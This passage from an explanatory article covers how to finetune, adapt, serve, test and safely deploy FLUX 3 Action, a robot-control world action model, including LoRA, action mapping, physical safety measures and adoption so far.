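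Future versions may need less memory. Black Forest Labs released an 8-bit build of Image Klein that runs on cards with 8 GB. That model is only slightly smaller, at 5.6 billion parameters, but it generates single images and doesn't process several camera views over two seconds.

Finetuning takes much more memory than running the model. A common set-up stores 16 bytes for each parameter: the parameter itself, a more precise copy, the correction for the current step, and two running averages of earlier corrections. For 7 billion parameters, that comes to 112 GB, and the video data needs more. An H200 might just have enough memory for small batches, but most teams would divide the work among several GPUs.

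Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less memory. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to each chosen layer:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is the layer's original table of numbers, and $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables whose product is the same size as $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. The program needs to store corrections and averages only for the numbers in $B$ and $A$.

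Black Forest Labs lists ready-made LoRA tools for Image Klein, but that is an image model, and its tools don't handle robot actions. LoRA also restricts how much each layer can change, so it may be too limited for a robot that moves very differently from those in the training data.

### Adapting it to a new robot

The cameras should be set up first, because moving one later can make the demonstrations less useful. A new robot doesn't need exactly the same views as the DROID set-up, but its views should show both the gripper and the objects, and stay the same from the first demonstration to daily use. π0.5's success rate dropped when the wrist camera moved, which shows how much a change of view can matter.

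The images also have to match the robot's position readings in time. In simulation, FLUX 3 Action moves the gripper at an average of 7.4 centimetres per second. At that speed, if the images arrive a tenth of a second late, the gripper is about 7 millimetres from where they show it, which can be enough to miss a small part.

**Next comes the action mapping**, which translates between the robot's own commands and the model's list of numbers. Most robots in BFL's training mix share the EE50 format, which probably describes hand movements. If a new robot records joint angles, its developers can calculate the hand's position and orientation from them. With these written as a matrix $T_t$ at time $t$, the movement to the next moment is

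$$\Delta T_t = T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+1}$$

When the model is running, the robot's software does the reverse by calculating the next hand position, $T_{t+1} = T_t\,\Delta T_t$, and then the joint angles that reach it.

This formula measures movement relative to the robot's hand. Other systems measure it relative to the robot's base, and mixing the two is dangerous. If the hand points down at the table, "forward" relative to the base moves it across the table, while "forward" relative to the hand drives it into the surface. Developers also have to convert recordings made at another rate, because a chunk of 32 commands lasts 2.13 seconds at 15 commands per second but 1.07 seconds at 30.

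They can check the mapping before training by converting a recorded demonstration into the model's format, converting it back and playing it on the robot. If the arm doesn't repeat the original movement, the mapping is wrong, and finetuning won't reliably compensate for it.

**The number of demonstrations needed** depends on the task and on how similar the robot is to those the model was trained on. Positronic's 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of robot operation, are a reference point for moving household objects between bins. The 30-minute figure from mimic is for FLUX-mimic and shouldn't be used as an estimate for this model. A team can start with a few hours of demonstrations, test the policy, and record more examples of situations where it fails.

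**Finetuning** then trains the model on these recordings. Developers usually set some recordings aside and, during training, compare the model's predicted movements with the movements in them. If the error keeps falling on the training recordings but rises on the ones set aside, the model is memorising. A low error still doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed at the task, because a recording can't show what happens after the robot makes a movement the human didn't.

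**The choice of checkpoint** affects finetuning as well as speed. The base checkpoint is the safest starting point because ordinary finetuning can undo distillation. It would train the step-distilled checkpoint to predict the average velocity again, and in the vase example, a single step in that direction ends in a collision. It would also gradually weaken the guidance built into the guidance-distilled checkpoint.

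A team that wants the faster versions on its own robot therefore usually has to finetune the base and then repeat the distillation. A small lab can skip the distillation and run the finetuned base with guidance. On a B200, that would take roughly 0.2 seconds per chunk, which is fast enough for handling objects that aren't moving.

**Serving** means running the model so that the robot can send it requests, usually on a computer beside the arm. The robot's program needs a rule for what to do when the model's output arrives late. Stopping the arm is usually safer than repeating the last command, but a robot holding a full cup should slow down gradually.

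**Testing** can begin with the motors off, by checking whether the predicted movements look reasonable. Developers can also decode the predicted video to help locate errors. If the video shows the robot reaching for the right cup but the gripper goes elsewhere, the action mapping may be at fault. If the video shows it reaching for the wrong cup, the model probably misinterpreted the scene or the instruction. Developers can then test slow movements in an empty workspace before trying the real task at full speed.

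### Games and computer use

Black Forest Labs tests navigation in games, which pose a problem similar to robot control because a player also looks at a changing picture and decides what to do next. Games are practical for these tests because a program can restart a level thousands of times and count how often the model reaches the goal, and nothing breaks when it fails. But finding a way through a building would be weak evidence of how well the model handles objects.

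The downloadable checkpoints probably can't play games without further training. Midtraining included game recordings, but BFL then finetuned the model to control a robot arm. To make the model play a particular game, a developer would have to map its output to key presses and mouse movements and finetune it on recordings of that game.

Speed would also be a challenge. On a B200, the step-distilled checkpoint takes 32 milliseconds, or about two frames at 60 frames per second, and the guidance-distilled checkpoint takes 102 milliseconds, or about six frames. That is fast enough for many games, but only if the model replans often, because it will soon make mistakes if it follows a two-second plan without new frames from the game.

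BFL expects the same approach to be useful for agents that operate a computer, but has not demonstrated this. Moving a pointer and scrolling are similar to navigating a game. Booking a flight, however, mostly requires reading text and remembering what the user wants, which language models already do well. Video compression can blur small letters, and knowledge of physics doesn't help a model identify the button that confirms a payment. A world action model may be most useful here as a fast assistant to a language model, as in BFL's hybrid for robots.

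### Keeping people safe

The safety measures that AI companies usually describe do little to make a robot arm safe. According to Move the Needle, BFL filtered the training data for Image Klein, added safety training and hired an outside company, Cinder, to evaluate both versions. Those measures aim to prevent harmful pictures, but a robot can injure someone while carrying out a harmless instruction such as "put the cup in the bin".

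FLUX 3 Action also reacts too slowly to be the only safeguard for people near the robot. If the robot carries out each chunk of actions in full, it can take about 2.2 seconds to respond to a change, during which the gripper travels about 16 centimetres at its average speed in simulation. The model might also not have learned to stop for a hand in the way, even when the hand is visible to its cameras.

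Protection therefore has to come from parts of the robot that don't depend on the model. The arm's controller can limit speed and force and reject any command that would move the arm outside a permitted area. A separate sensor can stop the arm when someone comes close, and people nearby need an emergency stop button within reach. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers such measures. Finetuning can change the model's behaviour unexpectedly, so developers should repeat their safety tests on each new version.

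A clean test record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a robot completes $n$ independent attempts without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 attempts without a collision, the true collision rate could still be 0.3%. At FLUX 3 Action's pace on PhAIL, a robot makes about 1,200 attempts in an eight-hour shift, so that rate would mean three or four collisions per shift.

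### Who uses it so far

Move the Needle reports that Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft already build on BFL's image models. It also reports that these models produced more than 51 million images on the creative platform Envato, about a quarter of all images generated there.

The best-documented use of FLUX 3 Action outside Black Forest Labs is Positronic's testing on real robot arms. Audi's robots use FLUX-mimic, not the downloadable model, so they aren't evidence that companies are adopting the released weights. Ten weeks is a short time to collect demonstrations, finetune a policy and test it for safe use in a factory.

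FLUX 3 Action was still second on RoboLab on 23 October, according to Move the Needle, but had dropped to a tie for sixth by early December. A laboratory starting a project now has more models to choose from than it would have had in September. The licence is a further obstacle for companies, and Le Fil IA doesn't expect to see the model in factories soon.
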